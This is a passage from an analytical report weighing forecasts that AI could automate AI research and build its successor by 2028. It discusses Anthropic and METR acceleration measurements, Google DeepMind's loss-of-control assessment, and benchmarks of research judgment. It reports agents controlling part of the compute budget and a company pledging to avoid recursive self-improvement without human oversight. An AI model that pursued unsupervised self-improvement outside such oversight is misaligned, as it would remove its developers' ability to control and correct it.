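Anthropic has one test aimed specifically at research judgment. Its researchers reviewed real Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which colleagues were investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a model had scored poorly. They found 129 moments when the person took a detour. They then showed various Claude models the session up to that point and asked them what to do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the person had chosen the better next step.

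Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. With 129 cases, each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Anthropic said this isn't a fair comparison between people and models, because it picked moments when the person was known to have chosen badly. A second researcher shown the same 129 moments would presumably also beat the original choice more than half the time. Anthropic doesn't report having tested this, so it's unclear whether a competent colleague would score above or below 64%.

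It did run the test on 127 other moments, when the person's next move had been strong, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If one decision in ten were a detour and the rest resembled the strong moves, a model that won 64% of the detours and 20% of the others would have the better idea about 24% of the time. Such a model would be a useful adviser, particularly if the researcher could tell which suggestions to accept, but it couldn't yet take over the decisions.

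### Is judgment the part that matters?

Favaro and Clark anticipated the objection that choosing what to work on matters most, and that without this ability Claude is a capable assistant that can't drive progress by itself. They admitted that it is "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods can produce such judgment. But they argued that most progress is incremental, so it depends more on how fast a laboratory can run experiments, and how many at once, than on anyone's brilliance.

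This argument overlooks the need for judgment. Even when the ideas are ordinary, someone still has to decide what to scale up, which of a hundred failures is worth repairing and whether a small improvement is real. These decisions matter more as experiments become easier to set up, because more experiments compete for limited computing power.

They also gave two more specific replies. In the cautious one, they grant that Claude may never develop good research taste. People would then spend most of their time setting direction, which Favaro and Clark estimate is a single-digit percentage of the work, and Claude would do the rest. Each researcher would direct far more work than before, and Favaro and Clark argue that this alone implies "compounding acceleration".

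The cautious reply supports a large but limited acceleration. If people must do 5% of the work and can't do it any faster, Amdahl's law caps the speed-up at 20 times. The reply doesn't support Clark's forecast, because a system that always needs people to set its direction can't build its successor alone.

Favaro and Clark's bolder reply is that taste may be one more thing AI fails at for a while and then learns. Models once couldn't explain why a joke was funny, work out what another person believed or solve linguistic riddles, and now they can. The 2028 forecast depends on this reply. The comparison is encouraging, but taste should be slower to train than those skills. An answer about a joke or a riddle can be marked in seconds, and a company can collect thousands of examples. Finding out whether a research direction was good may take months, and each attempt can use a lot of computing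 power. AI might still learn taste from records of past research, and the next-step test suggests that some of it is coming.

### Anthropic's figures since August 2026

By August, Anthropic's public position had moved closer to Clark's. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, the company was saying Claude could soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering.

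In September, Anthropic proposed a way to track this in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much AI research and development is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Claude "led" 26% of the work of developing Anthropic's models in August, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026). The share was zero in February. "Led" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise, which is very close to a 4 on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5.

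About 90% of the work was done in "collaboration" with Claude, meaning that Claude could do large parts of it under close direction. This figure presumably includes the 26% that Claude leads, since the two add up to more than 100%. None of the work was fully autonomous. Around 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic that month.

These figures are a better measure than lines of code because they cover whole tasks, including ones that involve no programming. But Anthropic decides what counts as a task and rates its own model, and a list of tasks may not show how much each one matters. If choosing the next big training run counts the same as writing a status report, Claude could lead most of the tasks while people still made every important decision.

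METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reported that a METR team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, reviewed internal performance data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change. It tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

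This is a change from the spring, when Anthropic attributed a jump in its models' scores to human research and not to help from AI, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the company's method. Both accounts may be right, since much of the work behind the spring models dates from the period when METR also thinks other causes mattered more. METR's result counts against Anthropic's estimate that doubling the pace would take a 40-fold gain in productivity, because the pace seems to have roughly doubled and nobody has reported a gain near that size.

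The doubling is uncertain, though. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included, and mostly reflects tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he allowed that the estimates could be wrong or that a bottleneck could still appear.

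### How well the data support 2028

Anthropic says the length of tasks that models can complete has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months previously. In March 2026, models could complete 12-hour tasks with a 50% success rate. If that length keeps doubling every four months, it will reach about 3,650 hours by the end of 2028, or nearly two years of one person's work. At the slower rate, it will reach about 315 hours, or two months of work. A large staff spends much more than two person-years building a frontier model, but a team of agents could divide the work, so the faster rate is at least compatible with Clark's forecast, while the slower rate would make it hard to believe.

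METR may not be able to say which rate holds. It could report only that Mythos Preview managed "at least" 16 hours, which was near the limit of METR's tests. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities were getting harder to measure.

The share of work that Claude leads rose from zero to 26% in six months. If it kept rising at that rate, it would reach 100% around January 2028, almost a year before Clark's deadline, but growth could speed up as models improve or slow down as only the hardest tasks remain. Even at 100%, people would still be writing the prompts and supervising. The event Clark forecasts requires full autonomy, and the share of work done with full autonomy was still zero in August.

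The evidence that AI will do nearly all the engineering by 2028 is therefore strong, and a forecast well above 60% would be reasonable for that part. The evidence on research direction is weaker. AI scored 20% against strong human moves in the next-step test, and people supplied the best ideas in the demonstration. Anthropic's data don't support 60% over 30% or 80%. Clark's 60% is his judgment of how likely models are to learn research taste in time. The most useful new evidence would be a repeat of the next-step test on later models, with a second group of researchers for comparison.

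Anthropic's choices may also make it hard to tell whether Clark's forecast was right. In June it wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if its rivals verifiably did the same. On 4 December 2026, Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", because of the company's uncertainties about alignment. A year earlier he had described letting AI train itself as a decision still to come. If Anthropic keeps to his new position, it could have a model in 2028 that is capable of building its successor but never let it do so unsupervised. Outsiders would then have to judge the forecast from partial tests and whatever Anthropic chose to publish.

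## Google DeepMind's later dates and its finding of no speed-up

Google DeepMind has set no public date for automating AI research. Its leaders have given dates for AGI, but they don't all define the term the same way.

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Hassabis, who still ran Google DeepMind at the time, put the chance of AGI by the end of the decade at about 50%. He defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities that people have, including the ability to come up with new scientific theories. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the company and its chief AGI scientist, gives even odds of AGI by 2028, a date he has held to for more than a decade. But Legg is forecasting what he calls minimal AGI, an agent that can do the kinds of mental work that people can typically do. He expects a system that matches the most exceptional people to take longer.

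The company itself has been vaguer. In a post that Legg co-signed, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that AGI "could be here within the coming years". The post introduced a technical safety paper that aimed to handle "significant acceleration", but only within limits, as quoted in *Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans*.

A system that met Hassabis's standard could do AI research, since people do it. His forecast therefore implies at least even odds of automated AI research by about 2030. Legg's forecast implies much less, because most people can't do frontier AI research, so a system could reach minimal AGI and still be unable to replace the company's researchers. AI research could also be automated before minimal AGI is reached, because current models are much better at some things than others. Kavukcuoglu, who now runs Google DeepMind, thinks a model that solves very hard mathematics but can't book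 a restaurant is not general enough, according to DeepTech's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026). A model like that might automate AI research before it could do an ordinary office job.

At Davos, Hassabis also said it remained to be seen whether the self-improvement loop could close without people in it. He thought coding and mathematics were easier to automate because a computer can check the results, whereas a prediction in chemistry or physics may need a slow experiment. He considered it much harder to come up with the question or hypothesis. Clark named a similar obstacle four months later but, unlike Hassabis, gave a probability and a date for overcoming it.

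Kavukcuoglu's view of AGI makes the company's dates harder to judge. He said on the company's podcast in November 2026 that there would never be a benchmark for AGI. Schock (2026), in *Deepmind*, reported that he thinks the sign of AGI will be whether people leave decisions to AI products. Being first to build AGI is still the company's "North Star", but that goal has no deadline.

### A straight line

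Google DeepMind has published more about whether AI is speeding up its research now. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) came out in October with the first of the Gemini 4 models, and its chapter on loss of control assesses automated AI research. The first finding is that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", where "end-to-end" means the whole process from an idea to a better model.

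To test whether the pace of progress had changed, Google had to compare models from different years. No single benchmark works for this for long, because old models score close to zero on hard tests and new ones score close to 100% on easy tests. So Google combined the results of 123 models on 92 benchmarks into one scale, the General Capability Index. Epoch AI, an outside organization, has a similar scale called the *Epoch Capabilities Index*.

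Indexes of this kind usually borrow a method from school examinations. Each model has an ability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*, which describes how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

A computer then searches for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the known scores at once. Not every model has to take every test, as long as their tests overlap enough to link the models.

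Google's index has risen in a straight line, by about 0.1 points a month. If the best model scores 50% on a benchmark with a steepness of 1, a year's rise of 1.2 points in ability would bring the top score to 77%, and a second year's rise would bring it to 92%. Progress on the test would appear to slow down, although ability had grown by the same amount each year. The index corrects for this, and its line would bend upwards if AI were speeding up research more and more.

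The line is good evidence against a large speed-up, but it can't rule out a small one. Going by the growth rates in the Google DeepMind report by Genewein and colleagues, better algorithms account for a little under half of the growth in effective computing power. Suppose the index rises in step with that growth, and AI makes algorithms improve 20% faster. The index would then rise by 0.109 points a month instead of 0.1. After six months, the models would be about two weeks ahead of the old trend, which is far too little to notice because individual models scatter around the line. If AI doubled the speed of algorithmic progress, the models would be nearly three months ahead, which would be easier to see.

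An index also covers only what its benchmarks test, and the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, as Kinniment and colleagues warned. A model that became much better at choosing experiments might gain little on the index.

### How much of the work AI does

Google's second finding is that "some components of AI R&D are getting automated, but humans remain involved". The supporting figures are mostly about code.

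| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes in which AI did roughly three-quarters of the work | 44% (April 2026) | 91% (September 2026) |
| Code changes that agents generated | 7.5% (April 2026) | 11.9% (September 2026) |
| Tasks solved in a 74-task engineering test | 27% (an earlier model) | About half (Gemini 4 Argon) |

AI now writes more than 75% of the production code. But The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that about 88% of code changes still need repeated guidance or contributions from a person. That share and the 11.9% that agents generated add up to about 100%, so the agents' changes are apparently the ones that needed no such help, though an engineer may still have asked for them.

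If the first row also counts the changes that agents generated, then changes that AI mostly wrote with a person's help rose from about 37% of the total in April to 79% in September. Changes that agents handled alone rose by only 4.4 percentage points. Google's engineers have largely stopped writing code by hand, but they still direct the work.

These five months of data aren't enough to work out the date that Google DeepMind has not given. The agents' share would reach 100% in early 2035 if it kept growing by the same number of percentage points each month, or in August 2028 if it kept growing by the same proportion. Both dates are extrapolated from two measurements, and code is only part of research.

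The engineering test measures ability more directly, since Google gives each model the same tasks. The earlier model solved 20 of the 74 tasks and Argon solved about 37. With so few tasks, each percentage has a margin of error of around ten points, but the gap is too large to be chance. According to DeepTech, OpenAI's agents improved at a similar rate on research tasks of two to four hours, completing 23% without help in March 2026 and 46% in October. When an agent fails half the time, someone still has to notice the failures, which fits the high share of code changes that people have to guide.

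### Why Google credited computing power and organisation

Gemini 4 Argon scored above the index's trend. Google attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment, and did not treat it as the first sign of the trend getting steeper.

Google had only one model above the trend line, which is not enough to show that the pace has changed. If a company gives one model far more computing power than the last, that model will land above the line even if research is going no faster than before. Later models will then follow a line parallel to the old trend but higher. If research were speeding up, the gap above the old trend would grow from one model to the next.

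The timing also supports Google's explanation. Kavukcuoglu said that each Gemini generation is built on at least a year of research, and that the team had chosen six or seven months earlier the research directions that led to its recent successes. Much of the research for Argon therefore took place when AI was doing a smaller share of the work. In April 2026, AI did most of the work on fewer than half of Google's code changes.

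Google DeepMind had room to improve its organisation. In August 2026 *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking*, by the chip and AI analysts at SemiAnalysis, criticised the company for "poor compute allocation" and for losing many of its reinforcement learning staff. It described the Gemini team and Google Cloud, which rents computing power to other companies, as fighting over the same chips. Google DeepMind has also given up separate teams for projects such as nuclear fusion and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, in favour of one general approach. Moving good people and scarce chips to Gemini could improve it quickly without any help from AI.

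SemiAnalysis drew the opposite conclusion at the time. It thought that Google Cloud had won the competition for chips and that Gemini's chance of returning to the frontier had "dropped to zero". Within four months, DeepTech reported that Gemini 4 Neon, which is not Google's most capable model, ranked third in the world on one combined test of intelligence. SemiAnalysis's prediction was wrong, but it may still have diagnosed the problem correctly, since a laboratory that had been using its computing power badly had an easy way to improve.

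### What Kavukcuoglu credited

On 29 November 2026, the Financial Times published an interview in which Kavukcuoglu gave a different explanation. He credited recursive self-improvement (RSI) with the recent gains in Gemini's abilities and the faster releases. The News International paraphrased him as calling it "a major factor", while *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* (Faridi, 2026) paraphrased him as calling it "a significant factor", so it is uncertain exactly how strong his claim was.

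He was more specific in an episode of the company's podcast published ten days earlier, where he said that Google DeepMind had not yet reached full RSI. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* described the company as still far from it.

Agents already control part of the computing power set aside for developing Gemini, and use it to plan, run and evaluate experiments. Kavukcuoglu expects their share to grow. This goes further than writing code on request, because the agents decide which experiments to run. But Radar Digital noted that Google has not disclosed how much of the computing power the agents control or how much of the recent improvement came from automation.

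Such work can be useful without changing the overall pace. In one published example, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses Gemini to write programs, scores them automatically and builds on the best ones. It found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres, which freed about 0.7% of the company's computing power worldwide. It also made one matrix calculation used in training Gemini 23% faster, which shortened the training by about 1%. These figures imply that the calculation took up only about 5% of the training time.

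Saving 1% on a training run that costs billions of dollars saves a lot of money, but it is a small amount of research progress. At the yearly rate of algorithmic progress that Genewein and colleagues use, the field already makes a 1% saving about every three days, and AI would have to keep finding savings that often to match it.

Improvements to scheduling and matrix calculations are also easy to check. The podcast's host, the mathematician Hannah Fry, asked about harder cases. She compared current agents to climbers who are good at going up their own mountain, and asked whether they could find a higher one. Her example was the move from recurrent neural networks, which process text one piece at a time, to the Transformer. Kavukcuoglu thought AI might make a discovery like that but said he had not seen it happen. He expects Google to be using a different architecture in five years, so it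 should be possible to see whether people or agents find it.

He did not know whether recursive self-improvement would keep accelerating or run into diminishing returns. His position is therefore quite close to what Hassabis said in January, despite the bolder headlines.

### Whether both accounts can be true

Timing explains little of the difference between the report and the interview, which appeared less than seven weeks apart. Google released three more models after Argon in that time, and Kavukcuoglu was talking about all four. AI may have contributed more to the later three, but the research behind them overlapped heavily with the research behind Argon, and little else can have changed in that time. If the share of code changes that agents generated kept growing as it had since April, it was only about 14% by the end of November.

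Different meanings of RSI explain much more. In *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, Faisal (2026) took Kavukcuoglu to mean that AI helps researchers design architectures, tune settings, generate training data and debug new models, and noted that he did not go as far as saying the loop runs on its own. Google's report is about whether the whole process has become faster. AI can do a great deal of that work without speeding up the whole process.

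Suppose the easy improvements are running out, so that each year's progress takes 30% more research effort than the year before. If the number of researchers stays the same and AI supplies the extra 30%, progress will continue at the old pace. Without AI, it would have been about a quarter slower. AI would then be a major factor in the year's gains, but the General Capability Index would still show a straight line. Something like this is quite likely at Google, because the whole industry has had to increase its spending enormously to keep progress steady.

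The release schedule doesn't contradict the report either, because a company can release models more often without its best model improving any faster. Four models in just over five weeks is fast, but several teams work on different generations at once, and Kavukcuoglu said Google might release six models in the year or more that one generation takes to develop. The four models differ in price and speed as well as ability. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has said that the company is good at distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Distillation can produce new models quickly without new research.

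Google's report attributed Argon's above-trend score to computing power and organisation, while Kavukcuoglu included it among the gains that RSI helped to bring about. These explanations might overlap, since spending on agents and the computers they use could count as organisational investment. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin had reportedly pushed the company to put more resources into RSI earlier in the year. But if agents had contributed much to the score, a report on automated research would probably have given them some of the credit.

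Each account also suited its purpose. The report belongs to an assessment under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, where evidence of rapid self-improvement would count as a risk. In the interview, Kavukcuoglu was explaining the recovery of a laboratory he heads, which analysts had dismissed in August, and self-improvement is a more impressive explanation than a larger share of the chips. Neither account is necessarily false. The report deserves more weight about pace because it rests on a measurement, whereas Kavukcuoglu gave no figure for the effect of RSI.

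More data from the index would help show whether RSI has begun to compound. If the old trend continues, the index will rise by about 1.2 points between October 2026 and October 2027. If RSI is compounding, the rise should be clearly larger, and larger again the year after. Google would also have to report how much computing power it used, since another big increase in computing power could produce the same faster rise. The most useful figures would be the share of that computing power the agents control and how often their experiments end up in a finished model.

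## How the forecasts compare with each other and with outside evidence

The companies' forecasts are hard to rank because few are about the same event and most don't include a probability. The table lists the main ones in roughly the order they were made.

| Speaker | Made | Event | Target date | Probability | Conditions | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | Alignment solved with the help of an automated researcher | Mid-2027 | None | None stated | Team dissolved in 2024 |
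| Amodei | March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | June to September 2025 | None | None stated | Missed |
| Anthropic's website | March 2025 | Powerful AI | Late 2026 or early 2027 | "We expect" | None stated | Not yet due |
| Altman | June 2025 | Systems that find "novel insights" | 2026 | None | None stated | Happened, at least in mathematics |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | Research intern | September 2026 | None; a goal | None stated | Met, by OpenAI's own definition |
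| OpenAI | October 2025 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | None; a goal | None stated | Not yet due |
| Kaplan | December 2025 | A decision on letting AI train itself | 2027 to 2030 | "Could" | None stated | Not yet due |
| Hassabis | January 2026 | AGI with all human cognitive abilities | End of the decade | About 50% | None stated | Not yet due |
| Legg | Held for over a decade | Minimal AGI | 2028 | 50% | None stated | Not yet due |
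| Clark | May 2026 | AI that could build its successor without people | End of 2028 | 60% or more | Scaling trends continue | Not yet due |
| Amodei | June 2026 | Powerful AI | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 | "Likely" | Scaling laws continue | Not yet due |

Some of these forecasts can be compared because one event includes another. Powerful AI includes automated research, so it can't be more probable than automated research by any given date. Amodei's forecast is therefore bolder than Clark's. If powerful AI is "likely" by mid-2028, as Amodei says, automated research must have a better than even chance by then. Clark gave automated research a 30% chance by the end of 2027 and 60% by the end of 2028, which works out at about 47% by mid-2028.

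Hassabis's even odds of AGI by about 2030 are compatible with Clark's forecast.

OpenAI gave no probability for its March 2028 goal, but Clark's forecast suggests a rough one. The simplest method is to spread Clark's 60% evenly over the 32 months from May 2026 to December 2028. Let *h* be the chance that the event happens in a given month if it hasn't happened already. Then

(1 − *h*)³² = 0.4,

so *h* is about 2.8%. Over the 23 months to the end of March 2028, the chance adds up to 1 − (1 − *h*)²³, or about 48%.

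A constant monthly chance would give 44% by the end of 2027, but Clark said 30%, so he evidently doesn't think the chance is constant. Using both of his figures lowers the result for March 2028 to about 39%. OpenAI's milestone is also easier to reach than Clark's, because its automated researcher may work under human supervision. Clark's forecast therefore implies a chance above 39% that some company will have an automated researcher by March 2028. The chance that OpenAI itself will have one could be lower.

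The closest outside comparison to Clark's forecast is Greenblatt's estimate from the same spring. He put the chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, about half of Clark's figure.

### The prediction about 90% of code

Amodei's prediction about code is the clearest example of a forecast whose date has passed. In a March 2025 interview, he said AI was three to six months from "writing 90 percent of the code" and "may" be writing essentially all code in twelve months. Programmers would still specify what a program was for and make the main design decisions. A photo caption in Fore's *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (2025) left out the "may" and reported that he predicted AI would write all code within a year.

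Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code, but didn't specify whose. If he meant the whole software industry, he was far off. After six months, The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, which gave the prediction an F and estimated from industry surveys that AI generated about 40% of all code. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* also concluded that AI was not yet writing 90% of code.

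A more generous reading is that he meant code at Anthropic. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined that version a little over seven months after the prediction, using public remarks and private conversations with Anthropic employees. It estimated that AI wrote about half of the lines merged into Anthropic's codebase. The share was probably closer to 90% if single-use scripts were also counted. A minority of teams had reached 90% of merged code.

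Amodei described this prediction as a success. In September 2025 he said Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code, although 70% would be a clear miss. A month later he told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, and journalists reported that answer. But when Benioff asked whether that meant all of Anthropic's code, Amodei narrowed the claim to "many teams".

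The Redwood Research author expected the actual wait to be 9 to 15 months, about two to three times the middle of Amodei's range. Anthropic's later figures fit the upper end of that estimate: Claude's share of merged code was above 80% in May 2026, 14 months after the prediction. The same proportional delay would move the website's forecast of powerful AI from early 2027 to between 2029 and 2031, but one late forecast is weak evidence for this correction.

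The author also guessed that a forecast of their own would have beaten Amodei's by a little over one bit. That isn't a large margin: it means giving slightly more than twice as much probability to what actually happened. The author praised Amodei for making a prediction that people could check, and criticized him mainly for not admitting that it was wrong.

Even if AI had written 90% of the code on time, we would have learned little about the speed of research. The author guessed that it would make engineers less than twice as fast, because AI makes it easy to produce low-value code. One reader objected that engineers are still responsible for the quality of what they merge, and expected a speedup of at least four times.

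The companies' other short-term forecasts did better. OpenAI declared its intern goal met on time, and its forecast of "very small discoveries" in 2026 was much too modest, since Claude and Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis that year. The sample is small, but so far company leaders have overestimated how fast AI would take over everyday work and underestimated how fast it would solve hard problems whose answers a computer can check. An AI would have to do both kinds of work to build its successor.

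### What outsiders forecast

Most outside experts expect much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported on an April and May 2026 survey of AI experts, the public and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). Respondents forecast when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. AGI meant a product on the market that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and that costs no more than five times as much to run as human labour.

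The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert put the date at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the median superforecaster put it at 2047. Without that assumption, the experts' probability of it happening by 2050 is about 40%, and it doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s.

The panel's milestone is far broader than Clark's. An AI could build its own successor and still be worse than the best human lawyers, or too expensive. But this difference probably doesn't explain a gap of more than 20 years. If AI automated AI research in 2028 and this made progress much faster, the other office jobs should follow within a few years. Someone who accepts both dates has to believe that progress will be slow after AI research is automated.

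The panel has also made errors, mostly by underestimating progress, whereas Amodei has tended to overestimate it. When the survey opened, AI could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 1.5 hours, by METR's measure. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey closed.

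In an earlier round, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis is one of these problems, and the proof came 14 years before that date. Murphy and colleagues also noted that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of company leaders' warnings.

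Other outsiders expect automated research sooner than the companies do. The AI Futures Project, which published the AI 2027 scenario, forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

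By August the group had a new method, described in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). It starts from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers, and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder at about May 2028. A METR study had found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought those figures were too low. Starting from 1.2, the same calculation gives a date about a year later.

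In November the group moved its forecast dates much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported that they all now thought a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down much. The term means AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human researchers in the world. Such a system could almost certainly build its successor, so this forecast is considerably bolder than Clark's, which gave a 30% chance of that happening by the end of 2027.

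Lifland and colleagues' main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. They calculated that this put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In August, they had judged that events were moving at only 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. This is a large change to base mainly on one estimate, particularly as METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues said they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors, but doubted these would change the main conclusion.

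### Tests of research judgment

Clark's forecast depends on whether AI learns research judgment in time. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this judgment in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using "shadow evaluations". They gave an agent the central question of a paper that wasn't yet public, so it couldn't look up the findings. The paper's authors, who had spent months on the same question, then reviewed the agent's answer.

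Sending the agents' papers to a conference instead would have meant relying on unreliable reviews. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice had two committees judge the same papers, and the results suggested that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if the process were repeated.

Kirgis and colleagues used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, one about the personas that language models adopt and how well developers can control them, and the other about detecting when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike its training data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented GPUs and web access for each question.

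The researchers rejected both results. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper scored 2 and the tables paper scored 1. The agents had done all the engineering, including repairing crashed GPU machines and running hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing.

The agents failed mainly because of poor decisions. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small, weak tests, and left more than half of their model budget unspent. An AI reviewer rejected every draft over about 15 rounds of revision, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the research.

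The AI reviewer spotted many of the faults that the human experts later found most serious. If AI can recognise good research before it can produce it, developers could use the reviewer's verdicts as a reward in training, and their models' judgment might improve quickly. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well.

The study covered only two questions, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. The team repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and saw nearly all the same failures, but companies have released stronger models since then. Before the experiments, 12 of the study's co-authors estimated the chance of at least a "weak accept", and their median estimate was 30%. Of the 11 who answered a question about engineering, 9 wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors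 they couldn't fix.

Newer models have also shown weak judgment in tests. In November Kinniment and colleagues added judgment tasks to METR's tests, including one in which models designed new evaluations of AI. METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

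*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety proposals is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test used 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher was confident and the scores differed by at least two points. Other researchers agreed on which proposal was better an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

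With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, so even the best result might be luck. The test also shows that people find this kind of judgment hard, since researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before the discussions and the filtering for confidence. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* argued that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

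*IdeaTaste* (2026) tests the earlier step of proposing research. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals using only literature up to 2025, and *IdeaTaste* compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models often picked the same problems as people but rarely proposed the same concrete plans. In blind expert reviews, the AI proposals fell furthest behind the real papers on expected success. Proposals unlike any human paper did worst, which suggests they were weak ideas rather than opportunities people had missed.

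The best evidence on the other side comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which measured skill at designing experiments. A model or a human expert chose which experiments to run on eight AI research problems, and the same coding agent carried out all of them, which separated judgment from programming ability. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one GPU. *TasteVal* compared the models with the best of at least two experts on each problem.

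The experts needed 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same results (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and the model cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert. For the best models, the computing ratio had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But the quality of their final results kept doubling about every 14.6 months.

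These results are compatible with the failures elsewhere. In TasteVal, the model is given a problem and gets a score after each experiment, whereas the agents in the shadow evaluations had to decide for themselves what counted as progress. Much of the work at AI companies is improving a known score, so AI could speed it up a great deal without being good at choosing problems. Jaffe and Sherburn calculated that if their trend continued and held for real frontier research, the median date for superintelligence in the AI Futures Project's model would move from mid-2030 to late 2028.

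### Task lengths and capability indexes

AI is improving fastest on tasks with checkable answers. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, in METR's November update, the best models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months. If that rate continued, the length would reach about five months of work by OpenAI's March 2028 date and about two and a half years by the end of 2028.

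Extrapolating this far is risky, partly because the same proportional increase in task length can be much harder at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the early growth in time horizons was therefore easier than it looked, but this can't explain the past year's growth, which was all above 30 minutes.

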